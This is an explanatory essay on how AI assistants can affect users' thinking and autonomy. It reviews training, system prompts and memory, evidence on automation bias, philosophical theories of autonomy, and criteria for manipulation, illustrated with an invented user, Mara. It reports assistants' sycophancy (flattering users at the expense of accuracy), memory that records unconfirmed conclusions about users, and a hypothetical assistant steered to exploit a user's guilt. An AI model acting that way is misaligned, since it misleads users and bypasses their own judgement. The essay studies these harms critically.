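# How AI systems affect users' thinking and autonomy, and how to assess the harm

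## What AI assistants do that their users cannot see or control

An AI assistant is a computer program that takes requests and replies in ordinary language. The best known is ChatGPT, from the American company OpenAI. People use assistants to explain a tax form or draft a letter, and also to think through private matters such as an illness or a failing marriage. A program so involved in a person's thinking can affect that person's autonomy, which means governing one's own life by one's own beliefs, values and decisions. *Cognitive integrity*, a project of the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, uses the newer term "cognitive integrity" for a similar idea, the capacity to think and decide on one's own terms rather than under engineered influence.

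A great many people are exposed. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap*, dated 29 September 2026, reports 1.2 billion weekly users. That figure may well overstate the number of separate people. *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026), from the trade site Radar Digital, points out that a 2025 study by OpenAI researchers and academics counted logins and browser cookies, so a person with two accounts was counted twice. It is unclear whether OpenAI still counts this way. Even if the figure is 50% too high, the actual number is 800 million.

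### How an assistant is built

An AI assistant is built on a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next in a passage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a research review to which more than 100 experts contributed, describes how developers make one. In pre-training, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples through the model. When the model predicts wrongly, an algorithm adjusts its weights, which are the strengths of the connections inside it. After weeks or months, this produces a base model, which holds a great deal of information but has no consistent way of responding to users.

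An assistant's manner comes from later training. In preference training, people score or compare the model's replies, and the developer adjusts the model towards the highly rated ones. Often a second model that imitates the human raters does much of the scoring. Because ratings record what raters liked, an inaccurate reply can still be rated highly. This is one suspected source of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. Bengio and colleagues report that general-purpose systems often show this tendency. For example, a model may judge a plan more kindly when the user presents it as her own than when she presents it as a stranger's.

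Users see an AI assistant's replies but not how it was trained. Developers know what data they used, what safety problems came up and how the model performed in internal tests, but they keep much of this private, sometimes for commercial reasons. Even an assessor with all of the developer's documents might be unable to explain why the assistant gave someone a particular piece of advice, because researchers often cannot trace how an input leads to an output.

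The company that offers the assistant, called its operator, adds its own instructions in a system prompt. The operator may be the developer or another business that pays to use the model. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026), a study of system prompts and users' views on them, describes these prompts as natural-language directives that take precedence over what the user types. They can govern how the assistant behaves and what values its replies express. Operators have changed assistants' behaviour dramatically by editing the prompt, and in some cases users protested. Companies vary widely in what they disclose, and most users cannot tell whether a warm reply comes from training or from an instruction to be warm.

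Advertising raises a similar difficulty. In *Expanding access to AI with ChatGPT ads*, OpenAI states that it labels ads clearly, keeps them separate from answers and does not let them influence what ChatGPT answers. Users can see the labels, but they cannot check whether ads influence the answers, though OpenAI's statement may well be true.

Many assistants also have a memory, made up of notes from earlier conversations that the software gives to the model along with a new message. Users can tell the assistant to remember something, but *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), a study of ChatGPT logs, found that the system made 95.36% of 7,051 memory updates automatically, without a direct command from the user. OpenAI's help page at about the same time told users, "You're in control of what ChatGPT remembers". These figures don't measure whether users minded, and many people may prefer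 software that takes notes without being asked. But a user who wants to know what the assistant has stored about her has to check for herself.

*A Life of Its Own* (2026), which compares the memory of assistants with that of companion programs built for emotional conversation, found that some systems record what the user said, while others also record conclusions about the user. For example, the memory instructions of one companion, Miru, cover the user's emotional triggers and habits. Such conclusions can be mistaken, and the user never confirmed them. When a reply sounds familiar, the user cannot tell from it whether the system relied on these conclusions or on the user's own words. Other designs are more careful. A companion called N.E.K.O keeps only conversations in which the user took part, and it records the user's corrections. The users in *What should AI forget?* (2026) often struggled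 with memory because they could not see it at work or tell what it was doing.

The assistant also changes while people are using it. Developers revise models after release to fix problems and add recent facts, and an operator can rewrite the system prompt or withdraw a model. Someone who has confided in an assistant for months may find that its manner has suddenly changed. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) proposes that platforms keep a public register of changes to how a system handles context, how it continues from one conversation to the next and which models are available, with the evidence behind each change. An assessor could then compare the dates of these changes with a user's conversations.

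| Part of the assistant | What the user can observe | What the user can change | What the user must take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Its replies, and usually its name | Which product to use; how to word a request | What text it learned from; what problems the developer found |
| Preference training | Habits of tone and agreement | Can ask for blunter replies, with uncertain effect | Whose ratings counted, and what they rewarded |
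| System prompt | Usually nothing, unless the operator publishes it | Can add personal instructions, which rank below the operator's | What the operator asked for, and why |
| Memory | Stored notes, where the product lists them | Can often delete notes or switch memory off | Which notes shaped a given reply; what the system inferred |
| Updates | A change of manner; sometimes an announcement | Little, short of leaving | What changed, when and on what evidence |

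### A friend, a doctor, a search engine and a feed

A person who asks a friend for advice can't fully inspect its sources either, but knows the friend's temper and loyalties and remembers how earlier advice turned out. Friends also get bored with a grievance or say that the other side has a point.

A doctor is like an AI assistant in that most patients cannot check the doctor's reasoning. Licensing, second opinions, complaints bodies and the doctor's duty to put patients' interests first make up for this. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) argues that developers owe users a similar fiduciary duty, meaning an obligation in law or ethics to act in another person's interest. Patients can already rely on the doctor's duty, but the developer's is so far only a proposal. The paper is concerned with harms that build up gradually as a user's relationship with an assistant deepens. Each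 instance is too slight for the user to notice, but the developer is well placed to see the pattern. The paper argues that a developer who could detect such a pattern but fails to has breached the duty, even if nobody could have prevented the harm. It acknowledges that detecting these patterns requires the developer to watch users more closely, which increases its power over them.

Users cannot see how a search engine ranks pages, but they can choose among the several named sources it lists. An assistant typically writes one answer, even when it adds links. A social media feed hides more than a search engine, because it selects posts using a record of what the user watched and for how long. However, other people made most of those posts for a general audience, whereas an assistant writes for one reader, in response to what she has just told it. CFG's *Why we turn to AI systems* treats feeds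 and chatbots together because both can appear to meet a need, such as coping with distress, while the person makes less use of their own ability to meet it.

### An invented case

Mara, an invented person, disagrees with her brother about their mother, who can no longer manage alone. He wants a care home, and Mara wants their mother to stay in her own house with paid help. Mara first asks an assistant with memory what home care costs. Over three months she comes back most evenings. She pastes in her brother's messages and asks what he means by them. By the end she is much surer of her view, the assistant writes her messages to him, and she has stopped asking her friends what they think.

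Mara may have been harmed or helped. Three months of questions about home care could have taught her enough to justify more confidence. Her friends may have tired of the subject, and people have always had help with difficult letters. But her story closely resembles one in *Situating Vulnerability* (2026), in which a user stops forming her own reasons, tolerating indecision and "consulting people who might disagree" as a system gradually takes over what she used to do herself. The paper also describes a softer kind of pressure, in which warm delivery and gentle repetition make one course of action feel like the user's own idea. Both descriptions are conceptual, with no estimate of how often these things happen. They are still a reason to treat Mara's own testimony with caution, because on this account surface consent is not evidence that a decision was hers.

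An assessor would have to answer at least these questions about her:

- What would count as harm here? It might be a false belief about her brother, a decision that is not really hers, or a damaged relationship.
- Did the assistant give her reasons she could examine, or did it move her in some other way?
- If something in the system pushed her, was it the training, a line in the system prompt, a stored note about her brother, or an update halfway through?
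- How sure would she be by now if she had never used it?
- Can she still weigh her brother's case, and write to him, without help?
- Did flattery or attachment to the assistant draw her away from her friends?
- Do the conversations themselves contain signs of trouble, and how common are those signs among other users?
- Is the evidence good enough for anyone to act on, and should that be Mara, the operator or a regulator?

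### What an experiment can measure

Mara's history cannot show how sure she would be without the assistant, because nobody can rerun the three months. Researchers can answer the question for groups by running a randomised experiment. They might recruit 1,000 people with a family dispute and randomly assign some to use an assistant and the rest to a control group that does not. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average at the start, including in ways nobody thought to measure. If the assistant's users are later surer of themselves than the control group, by more than luck would explain, the assistant is the likely cause.

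The control group determines which effect a study measures. Comparing users of a flattering assistant with people who consult nobody measures the effect of having an assistant at all. To measure the effect of flattery, the study has to compare them with people who use a less flattering assistant. The result is also an average, so it can be zero even if some participants became much surer and others much less sure.

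Percentage points and percentage increases are easy to confuse. Suppose 40% of the control group refuse any compromise with their relative, compared with 50% of the people who used the assistant. The difference is 10 percentage points (50 minus 40), but it is also a 25% increase, because 10 is a quarter of 40. A headline writer could use either number.

A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average. If people rate their certainty from 0 to 100, and the scores follow a bell curve with an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 20, about two-thirds of people score between 40 and 80. An assistant that raised everyone's score by 5 points would have an effect of 0.25 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the middle of the control group to above roughly 60% of it. Researchers can use this unit to compare studies that used different scales, but it doesn't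 measure whether a shift of that size matters in anyone's life.

### How firm the evidence on autonomy is

In the "Risks to human autonomy" section of their review, Bengio and colleagues conclude that AI systems can affect people's thinking skills, how they form beliefs and preferences, and how they make and act on decisions, and that these effects vary with the user, the context and the kind of use. They describe much of the evidence as early, and it is uneven.

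The evidence looks strongest on automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. In a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, people who checked an AI's suggested labels were less likely to correct its mistakes when a correction took extra effort or when they held favourable attitudes to AI. The experiment randomly assigned the effort required but not people's attitudes, so the finding about attitudes shows only a correlation.

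The evidence that skills decline is weaker. One clinical study found that doctors' ability to detect tumours unaided had dropped by 6% three months after AI support was introduced, though the review does not make clear whether this means percentage points. The study compared doctors' performance before and after, so other changes in those months could also explain the drop. Another study, of 666 people, linked heavier use of AI tools with lower scores on a critical-thinking questionnaire, but the participants assessed themselves, and people who dislike effortful thinking may use AI more. Bengio and colleagues call this research nascent.

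Findings on emotional ties to chatbots conflict. Some studies link heavy use of companion programs to more loneliness, others find that chatbots reduce loneliness, and at least one found no measurable effect on emotional dependence or social health. OpenAI's data indicate heightened attachment to ChatGPT in about 0.15% of weekly users, which was roughly a million people when the service had 700 million. The review found no clear evidence that chatbot use causes any particular mental illness.

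The review covers research published before December 2025, so it does not include the experiments of 2026. It says the gaps exist partly because independent researchers can rarely study real conversations, and partly because few studies have followed users for long. According to the review, the idea that individual losses of autonomy could add up to effects on whole societies remains highly speculative. Researchers also have not agreed on how to define autonomy in people's dealings with AI, so two studies that claim to measure it may be measuring different things.

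## Deciding what counts as harm to autonomy or cognitive integrity

Suppose the assistant correctly tells Mara that her mother qualifies for a council grant towards home care. Mara believes it without checking and starts to plan around the money. An assessor needs a standard to decide whether this harmed her, and the available standards disagree. Some concern process harm, the wrong done by how an influence works, whether or not it succeeds. Others concern outcome harm, the damage done when an influence changes a person's beliefs or actions against her interests.

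### Theories of autonomy

Philosophers of autonomy try to explain what makes a motive a person's own. Harry Frankfurt gave one of the best-known answers in a 1971 essay, quoted in course notes from Pomona College. He thought people differ from other creatures because they can form "second-order desires", which are desires about their own desires. Konigsberg's *Cognitive Sovereignty* gives the example of a smoker who craves a cigarette and wishes she didn't. If she acts on the wish, she has reflected on the craving and chosen which desire to follow. For Frankfurt, a person acts freely when she wholeheartedly wants to be moved by the desire that does move her. He was writing about free will, but writers on autonomy adopted the idea.

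In *The Concept of Autonomy*, Dworkin (1981) argued that autonomy requires a person to identify with the influences that motivate her, and to come to do so in a way that meets procedural constraints. If a hypnotist made Mara want to move her mother into a care home and also made her glad to want it, her gladness would not make the desire autonomous. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, Dworkin's weaker 1988 version requires only that a person be able to ask herself whether she identifies with a desire.

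The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) sets out two objections to such theories. The first is that "identifying" with a desire might mean merely admitting that one has it, which an addict can do, or approving of it, in which case traits a person dislikes would not count as their own. The second is that the theories lead to a regress. If manipulation can corrupt a desire, it can also corrupt the person's judgement of that desire, so a further judgement must check that one, and so on without end.

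Christman (1991), in *Autonomy and Personal History*, looked instead at how the desire came about. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes his three conditions. First, the person did not resist the desire's development when she paid attention to it, or would not have resisted if she had. Second, her lack of resistance is not due to anything that inhibits self-reflection. Third, her reflection is minimally rational and free of self-deception. To apply this to Mara's wish to keep her mother at home, an assessor could take Mara through three months of conversations and see whether she objects to how the wish grew.

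Christman revised the test in 2009. The new version, quoted in Quante's *Autonomous by default* (2012), concerns a person's basic values and commitments. She must be competent to act on them and able to reflect critically on them. She must also be someone who would not be alienated from them if she reflected on an adequate account of their history. Christman counts her as alienated if she feels and judges that they have no place in an acceptable story of her life. Quante objects that the test does not specify how strong the alienation must be. If only deep alienation counts, hardly anyone short of a psychic breakdown fails, and if mild alienation counts, most people fail. He proposes treating people as autonomous until someone gives a specific reason to doubt it.

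Other theories give more weight to a person's social circumstances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* calls an account "relational" if it treats people as socially and historically embedded, and shaped by factors such as race and class. A woman who defers to everyone else's wishes and, when asked, approves of doing so is a hard case for theories of autonomy. She might pass Frankfurt's test, but *Autonomy, Oppression, and Gender* (Veltman and Piper, 2014) describes how oppression can stunt the abilities people use to reflect on their lives.

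Catriona Mackenzie's chapter *Relational autonomy* distinguishes self-determination, self-governance and self-authorization, which roughly mean having real options, being able to choose in line with who one is, and regarding oneself as entitled to decide. *Personal autonomy according to Catriona Mackenzie's relational theory of autonomy* counts seven conditions under these headings and says that any assessment should depend on context. For example, if Mara has learned over many years that her opinion counts for little in her family, an assistant that always tells her what to do could deepen the problem, even if each piece of advice is sound.

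Some theorists go further and judge the values themselves. *Autonomy, ethical* (Reath, 1998) describes an approach under which people lack autonomy if their values are clearly bad for them or morally flawed. An assessor of AI systems who takes this approach risks calling Mara manipulated because she reached a conclusion the assessor dislikes.

### Competence and authenticity with an AI adviser

*Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) applies these ideas to people who use AI when making decisions. It divides autonomy into competence, which covers abilities such as memory, planning and self-control, and authenticity, which requires that a person's values be her own. It assesses both within a particular area of life, since someone can lose autonomy in one area and keep it elsewhere. For example, a doctor might become less able to make her own diagnoses but still manage her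 finances well.

Competence includes knowing when to doubt a tool. Radiologists, for example, learn to notice when a patient isn't holding their breath during a scan, because this spoils the image. AI systems rarely show such warning signs, and their wrong answers can look just like right ones. Buijsman and colleagues argue that users then cannot reliably judge when relying on the system serves their aims, so they trust it too much or too little. Competence can also decline as people stop practising a skill or lose confidence in their unaided judgement.

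Buijsman and colleagues follow Christman in judging whether a person's values are authentic by asking how they came about. As a minimum condition, they propose that a person must in principle be able to become aware that her values have shifted, because otherwise she cannot judge whether the change suits her. In one experiment they cite, people wrote about whether social media is good for society with help from a model biased towards one side. Their posts, and the opinions they gave afterwards, tended to follow the bias. Only 10% noticed the bias when it matched their existing view, and 30% when it contradicted it. The experiment is good evidence that people can miss an influence on their opinions, but much weaker evidence that an assistant can alter someone's deepest values, which Buijsman and colleagues put forward as a hypothesis about repeated use.

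They don't object to every loss of autonomy. A programmer who can no longer write code unaided may be better off if she produces better software with an assistant. They worry more about losses of autonomy in decision-making and values, partly because someone whose values have changed may not notice and may resist changing them back.

### Cognitive integrity and related rights

Under CFG's full definition, cognitive integrity means that a person can direct her own attention, decisions, critical thinking and emotional regulation, and can act on her own goals without an external system steering her. The definition allows influence, which CFG describes as part of how people develop, as long as it works through processes the person can in principle notice, evaluate against her goals and contest. The influencing system must also not use superior knowledge of her weaknesses, or power over them,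 to bypass her deliberation.

CFG prefers this standard to the more familiar one of mental health because a diagnosis may come only after months or years of harm. Depression also has many causes, so a company can always point to the others. Under CFG's standard, the evidence would have to show that a specific feature of a product contributes to a known kind of harm, but not that the feature made anyone ill. A company also couldn't dismiss a complaint because the user was a healthy adult, since CFG treats everyone as vulnerable to some degree. The standard's weak point is the phrase "in principle". Mara could in principle learn what the operator's system prompt contains, if someone leaked it. A strict assessor would replace the phrase with "in practice", and many more products would then fail.

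Several rights cover similar ground:

- **Mental integrity.** Article 3 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights protects mental integrity alongside physical integrity. CFG reads it as suggesting strong limits on practices that deliberately target and degrade people's cognitive functions for commercial gain. Harm that nobody intended fits this reading less well.
- **Freedom of thought.** Article 10 protects the holding of opinions. CFG, drawing on legal scholarship, argues that it also guards against illegitimate changes to opinions and supports the conditions in which people form them. CFG thinks this may be the strongest legal basis for protecting users, though neither article binds companies directly.
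- **Cognitive liberty.** Wrye Sententia and Richard Glen Boire coined this term in debates about drugs and brain technology. It means that nobody may force a person to alter her mind, and also that nobody may forbid her to. A defender of cognitive liberty could therefore oppose a ban on flattering assistants, if adults knowingly choose them.

Konigsberg proposes the term "cognitive sovereignty" for a set of abilities rather than a right. A person has it if she can notice when a tool is doing her reasoning for her, stay engaged with how she forms her beliefs, and tell a conclusion she reached from one she merely absorbed. Konigsberg's example is someone who has approved a legal brief written with AI and can no longer identify which arguments were hers. This could happen even if the assistant were honest and its workings fully public. CFG's standard focuses more on what the system does to the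 person.

### Situational disempowerment

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) defines disempowerment for use in assessing real conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant. Under its definition, a person is situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values. Values here means deep guiding principles, not passing preferences. A conversation is disempowering to the extent that it moves the person in any of these directions.

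Their example is a person deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince him that the site is degraded scrubland when it holds endangered species. Or he might know the facts but, under pressure he doesn't notice, adopt the view that economic needs should come before the environment. Or his facts and values might be sound, but he is short of time and asks the assistant to write his public comment, which then misstates his position. The example also applies to an assistant that pushes him to oppose the development.

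Sharma and colleagues judge disempowerment by what happens to a person, not by which abilities she retains. The man who sent the misleading comment was disempowered even though he could have written his own. Losing a skill is therefore not enough to count as disempowerment. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation can still see the world accurately and act on her values. The loss matters only if she needed the skill for one of those things. Deference is not enough either, because children reasonably defer to parents and some adults choose relationships in which another person has authority. Deference becomes disempowering if it leads to false beliefs, inauthentic judgements or actions that don't fit the person's values.

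This definition is easier to apply than most, partly because its authors chose it for that purpose. Privacy restrictions limited them to single conversations, so they needed something that might show up in one. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, which has an interest in how people define harm from its product, but the definition is not obviously lenient. Under it, an assistant that makes an honest mistake about a bus timetable has slightly disempowered the user, though many people would just call that an error. But an assistant that flatters someone into a true belief has not disempowered her, as long as her value judgements and actions are unaffected.

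### The grant, judged by each standard

Frankfurt's theory concerns desires, so it barely applies to Mara's belief in the grant. Dworkin's theory, at least as Vice (1999) states it in *Personal Autonomy*, also covers beliefs, and requires the person to identify with them after critical reflection. Mara hasn't reflected on her belief, so strictly it is not yet autonomous, but the same is true of nearly everything people learn from timetables and weather forecasts. Dworkin's later version requires only that she be able to ask herself whether she accepts the belief, and she is able to do that.

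Christman left open whether his 1991 conditions apply to beliefs. If they do, the verdict depends on facts Mara doesn't have. She probably wouldn't object to having learned about the grant by asking a question. She might object if she found out that a home-care company had paid the operator to mention grants at every opportunity, even though the grant would be just as real. The 2009 version requires an adequate account of the history, so an assessor would need to see the system prompt. On a relational theory, one fact about a grant matters little unless it is part of a pattern in which Mara stops treating herself as entitled to decide.

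Buijsman and colleagues' standard gives the clearest reason for concern. Mara could not tell whether the assistant's answer was a good one, and would have planned around an invented grant just as readily. That is a weakness in her competence, even though she was right. The loss may be worth accepting, since the alternative was an evening of reading council regulations.

The episode seems to meet CFG's conditions, because Mara knew where the claim came from and could have rung the council, and nothing exploited a weakness of hers. It would not violate mental integrity or freedom of thought on any ordinary reading, and cognitive liberty would if anything support her choice to use the assistant. Konigsberg allows tools to supply information that a person then works with, so Mara's cognitive sovereignty is intact if she remembers that the assistant told her. It would be in doubt if she came to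 believe she had worked out her mother's eligibility herself. Under Sharma and colleagues' definition, the belief is not disempowering, because it is true.

If the assistant had instead told her that her brother was being selfish, and she had accepted that, she would have adopted a moral judgement along with whatever facts lie behind it. An assessor would then have grounds for concern under several of these standards.

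### If the assistant is part of her mind

Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that a person's mind can extend beyond her head. Under their parity principle, a process that we would count as thinking if it happened inside the head should also count as thinking when it happens outside. In their best-known example, a man with Alzheimer's disease relies on a notebook the way other people rely on memory. If an assistant can play the same role, Mara's belief in the grant came from her own extended mind, and it makes little sense to say that something outside her displaced her thinking.

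Konigsberg gives three replies. First, a notebook returns what its owner put in, whereas an assistant produces arguments and conclusions its user may never have reached. Second, the user cannot see how the assistant arrived at its answer, so the assistant is poorly integrated with the rest of her thinking, even if it is reliable and she trusts it. Third, even if the assistant counts as part of her mind, she may lose the ability to think without it.

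The first two replies are weaker than they look, because a brain also produces new ideas and nobody can inspect how their own brain does it. The third is better, but losing an unaided ability is sometimes harmless, as with satellite navigation. A stronger reply may be that an assistant also serves someone else's purposes. The operator can rewrite its instructions without telling Mara, and nobody can do that to her memory or to a notebook in her drawer. The objection therefore works best for tools that the user controls.

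### If trusting it is rational

People depend on others for most of what they know, and Mara would be foolish to reject a source better informed than she is. Konigsberg replies that a belief based on testimony is only as well justified as its source, and that an AI system has no proper credentials because it doesn't understand what it says. This seems too strong. People are right to trust a thermometer that has proved accurate, even though it understands nothing. They can also be right to trust an assistant on a given kind of question if it has proved accurate on that kind.

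Buijsman and colleagues identify a difficulty that is harder to answer. An assistant may be right about grants 95 times in 100, so Mara can reasonably believe its next answer, but that record doesn't help her spot the five wrong ones. How much this matters depends on the stakes and on how easily she can check. She should check with the council before she turns down a care home place because of the grant.

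The objection largely succeeds for matters of fact, where an assessor should not treat unchecked trust as harm in itself. Values are more contested. Sharma and colleagues hold that people must discover their values for themselves, so an assistant that substitutes its own judgement risks disempowering the user even if its intentions are good. Many people would disagree, having taken moral advice from a priest or a grandmother without feeling any less themselves. But nobody knows better than Mara what she cares about, so the case for deferring to a better-informed source is weak on that question.

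### If every belief has outside causes

Mara's parents, her friends and perhaps a television documentary shaped her views on care homes long before she used an assistant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the critics' point that even the language people use to reflect on themselves is a social product. If harm means departing from an uninfluenced self, nobody can show that the assistant harmed Mara, because she never had such a self to compare with.

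Few of the theories require a self free of outside influence, however. Christman begins by saying that no person is self-made, and CFG accepts that outside influence forms everyone. Both distinguish between kinds of influence. Learning about the grant and being worn down by repetition are both outside influences, but Mara could examine the first and might well reject the second if she saw it clearly.

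Christman himself points out a gap in this reply when criticizing rival theories. Manipulators could condition a person so thoroughly that her desires all fit together and she keeps developing her life along the lines they chose, so her approval would show very little. Christman's condition about factors that inhibit self-reflection is meant to exclude such cases, but an assessor still has to identify those factors without relying on what she says. Buijsman and colleagues raise a similar worry that, after large-scale manipulation, it might be hard to tell which values were authentic in the first place.

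In practice an assessor can use a more modest baseline. Mara's messages from before the first conversation would show what she thought then, and a control group would show how people in similar disputes change without an assistant. Both baselines reflect other influences, but they help isolate what the assistant added. The assessor must still judge whether that addition was bad.

Quante's default is useful because it puts the burden of proof on whoever alleges harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a related reason for caution by distinguishing basic autonomy, which any workable definition must grant to most adults, from ideal autonomy, which perhaps nobody achieves. An assessor who demands the ideal will find harm everywhere and may justify interfering with adults who are managing well.

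### What an assessor has to measure

| Standard | What to measure | Where the evidence could come from |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsement on reflection | Whether the user stands by the motive when she thinks about it | Interviews, ideally away from the assistant |
| History of the desire | Whether she would have resisted, had she known how it developed | Full conversations and system prompts, which she then reviews |
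| Relational autonomy | Her real options, and whether she sees herself as entitled to decide | Her circumstances and relationships, before and after |
| Competence and authenticity | Whether she can spot bad answers and cope unaided; whether her values shifted unnoticed | Tests with planted errors; unaided tasks; repeated surveys of values |
| Cognitive integrity | Whether she could notice, evaluate and contest the influence; whether the system exploited a weakness | Product tests and design documents |
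| Cognitive sovereignty | Whether she can tell her own reasoning from the assistant's | Her account of who contributed what, checked against the conversations |
| Situational disempowerment | Whether her beliefs are accurate, and whether her judgements and actions fit her values | Independent facts, and good knowledge of her values |

The rights are missing from the table because a lawyer would have to turn each into a specific legal test before anyone could measure compliance.

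Conversations alone are not enough to apply any of these standards. They might show that the assistant wrote Mara's message to her brother, but not whether the message said what she would have wanted to say. Sharma and colleagues therefore mainly measured disempowerment potential, meaning features of a conversation that could lead to situational disempowerment, whether or not they do. They compare this to the position of a doctor, who controls a patient's access to medicines and much of what the patient understands about her illness. That control creates the potential for disempowerment even if the doctor behaves impeccably. Sometimes a user later writes that she regrets following the assistant's advice, which is evidence of actual harm. But a user who never complains may be content or may not have noticed the harm.

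## Telling manipulation from legitimate influence

Mara writes that she might visit the care home her brother likes. The assistant replies that her mother would feel abandoned there, and Mara drops the idea. The assistant may have been reminding her of something her mother had said, or using her guilt to sway her. To tell the difference, an assessor needs a criterion for manipulation, and philosophers have not agreed on one.

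They do roughly agree that rational persuasion offers reasons and evidence a person can examine, whereas manipulation bypasses or weakens her reasoning. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) explains why this contrast is inadequate as a test. People accept most testimony without deliberating about it, yet a doctor who tells a patient her blood type isn't manipulating her. Peer pressure can be manipulative even when its target is reasoning well about what her friends will think.

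### Deception, coercion and nudging

Deception means deliberately causing a false belief. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, and *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) both treat it as a special case of manipulation. Manipulation is broader because a manipulator can also use true statements. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, someone who wants to keep another person off a plane tells her about real, recent crashes.

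Coercion leaves the victim only one acceptable option but does not impair their reasoning. If a company locked away Mara's three months of notes and demanded payment for them, she would understand her position and might pay for good reasons.

A nudge changes how a choice is presented without removing options or greatly changing their cost. For example, when a government makes organ donation the default, registrations rise sharply, partly because opting out takes effort. Some people call this beneficial manipulation, while others object that it still overrides deliberation. An app that turns memory on by default also nudges its users. Whether a nudge is manipulative depends on the criterion used for manipulation.

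### Hidden influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how she decides. On their account, quoted in Klenk's *(Online) manipulation* (2021), an influence is covert if the person isn't conscious of it and couldn't easily become aware of it by trying to work out what was affecting her decision.

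The criterion works best when someone has planted a motive. Suppose the assistant has stored a note that Mara feels guilty about moving away from her mother, and the operator has used the system prompt to instruct it to bring up such feelings whenever a user has doubts about home care. Mara would think she was just remembering her duties. She couldn't weigh the operator's motive against her own reasons because she wouldn't know about it, and if she found out, she would probably feel manipulated.

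Klenk rejects the criterion that manipulation must be hidden, but gives a good argument for it. If someone influences Mara openly and she willingly goes along, it is hard to say what was wrong. If she doesn't go along willingly, the influence looks like coercion. So manipulation seems to be a separate category only if the victim doesn't see it.

Klenk objects that the criterion covers both too much and too little. It covers too much because plenty of innocent influence goes unnoticed. A patient may be unaware of what a nurse does during her operation, and people make many ordinary decisions using mental shortcuts they don't notice. It covers too little because some manipulation is open. In a case Klenk takes from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, a father who doesn't want his daughter Janice to visit New York keeps telling her that her parents will be "sick with fear". She can see what he is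 doing, but she feels terribly guilty and cancels the trip. In a case from Moti Gorin, an employee openly tempts a colleague, a recovering alcoholic, to drink again so that he will get the promotion they both want. Klenk adds an online case in which Zaire, who works in digital marketing, sees more and more advertisements for baby products as she approaches 30. She knows exactly how the targeting works and that the advertisers want her money, but she still begins to doubt her decision not to have children.

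Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation. They answer such cases by classifying influence that someone knows about as persuasion if she assents to it and coercion if she doesn't. Neither label fits Janice well, because her father left her free to go and she gave in to her guilt without deciding that it was a good reason to stay.

Klenk also objects that Susser and colleagues' definition makes the verdict depend too much on the victim, and sometimes on her luck. Under that definition, manipulation has occurred only if the influence stayed hidden, so if a buyer sees through a car salesman's appeal to her pride, he has merely tried to manipulate her. Klenk adds that the definition encourages governments to train the public to spot tricks when they should be regulating the people who use them. An assessor can avoid most of these problems by judging the attempt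 rather than its success, but that still doesn't cover Janice's father, who wasn't trying to hide anything.

The criterion also has to specify whether the aim, the psychological mechanism or the origin of the message must be hidden. Klenk points out that if origin counts, any unlabelled AI-written text is manipulative. Since users can't see an assistant's training and rarely see its system prompt, a loose reading would make everything it writes covert. A more sensible reading is that an influence is hidden if it violates an assumption the user reasonably relies on. Mara doesn't know how preference training works, but she assumes that no care company has paid for the advice she gets about her mother.

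### Inducing a mistake

In *Manipulation* (2025), Noggle defines manipulation as influence that works by introducing a mistake into a person's mental states or processes. He calls this the Mistake Account and returned to it in *The Mistake Account of Manipulation* (2026). In an earlier version, the trickery account, the manipulator tries to make someone violate a norm of belief, desire or emotion. Under these norms, beliefs should be true, desires should be for things the person has reason to want, and emotions should suit the situation.

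A clear case is the fraudster who texts a parent, pretends to be her child and asks for money. The account also explains what is wrong with the stories about plane crashes, which are true but leave the listener more afraid of flying than the risk warrants. It doesn't require manipulation to be hidden, so it can cover a guilt trip that the victim sees through.

Open pressure was harder for the trickery account to explain, because it may involve no trick. *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation* (2020) brings the two together, and on Klenk's reading it does so by treating pressure as another attempt to induce a mistake. For instance, someone who gives in to constant nagging may be placing more weight on peace and quiet than she thinks it deserves.

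Janice's father is still a difficult case because he sincerely believes that she ought to feel extremely guilty. In Noggle's original version, a mistake means a mistake by the manipulator's own standards, so her father isn't trying to induce one. He probably is if the standard is objective, but an assessor would then have to decide how guilty Janice should feel about the holiday.

Covert influence that improves someone's judgement is also hard to classify. Suppose Mara's friends secretly agree to each mention, as if by chance, how well their own parents settled into care homes. The stories are true and give Mara a more accurate picture of care homes. Many people would say her friends had manipulated her, even though they misled her only about why the subject kept coming up.

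Klenk is more concerned with cases in which nobody intends to cause a mistake. Website owners can use software that tries several designs on visitors and automatically adopts the most effective. That design may make a subscription quick to start but exhausting to cancel, even though the owner only wanted more sales. If an assessor dropped the requirement of intention and judged only whether an influence works through a mistake, an assistant that misread a council's web page would count as manipulating everyone it misinformed.

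### Indifference to reasons

Klenk's own criterion concerns why the influencer chose a particular method. In Klenk's 2021 version, a person acts manipulatively if and only if two things are true:

- She aims to get someone to do, think or feel something by a certain method.
- She disregards whether that method reveals to the other person whatever reasons there are for doing, thinking or feeling it.

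Roughly, the manipulator would have used the method even if it had revealed no reasons. Klenk first called this influence "careless" but later preferred "indifferent", because manipulators often plan carefully. The definition covers only manipulative action, not whether the other person was in fact manipulated.

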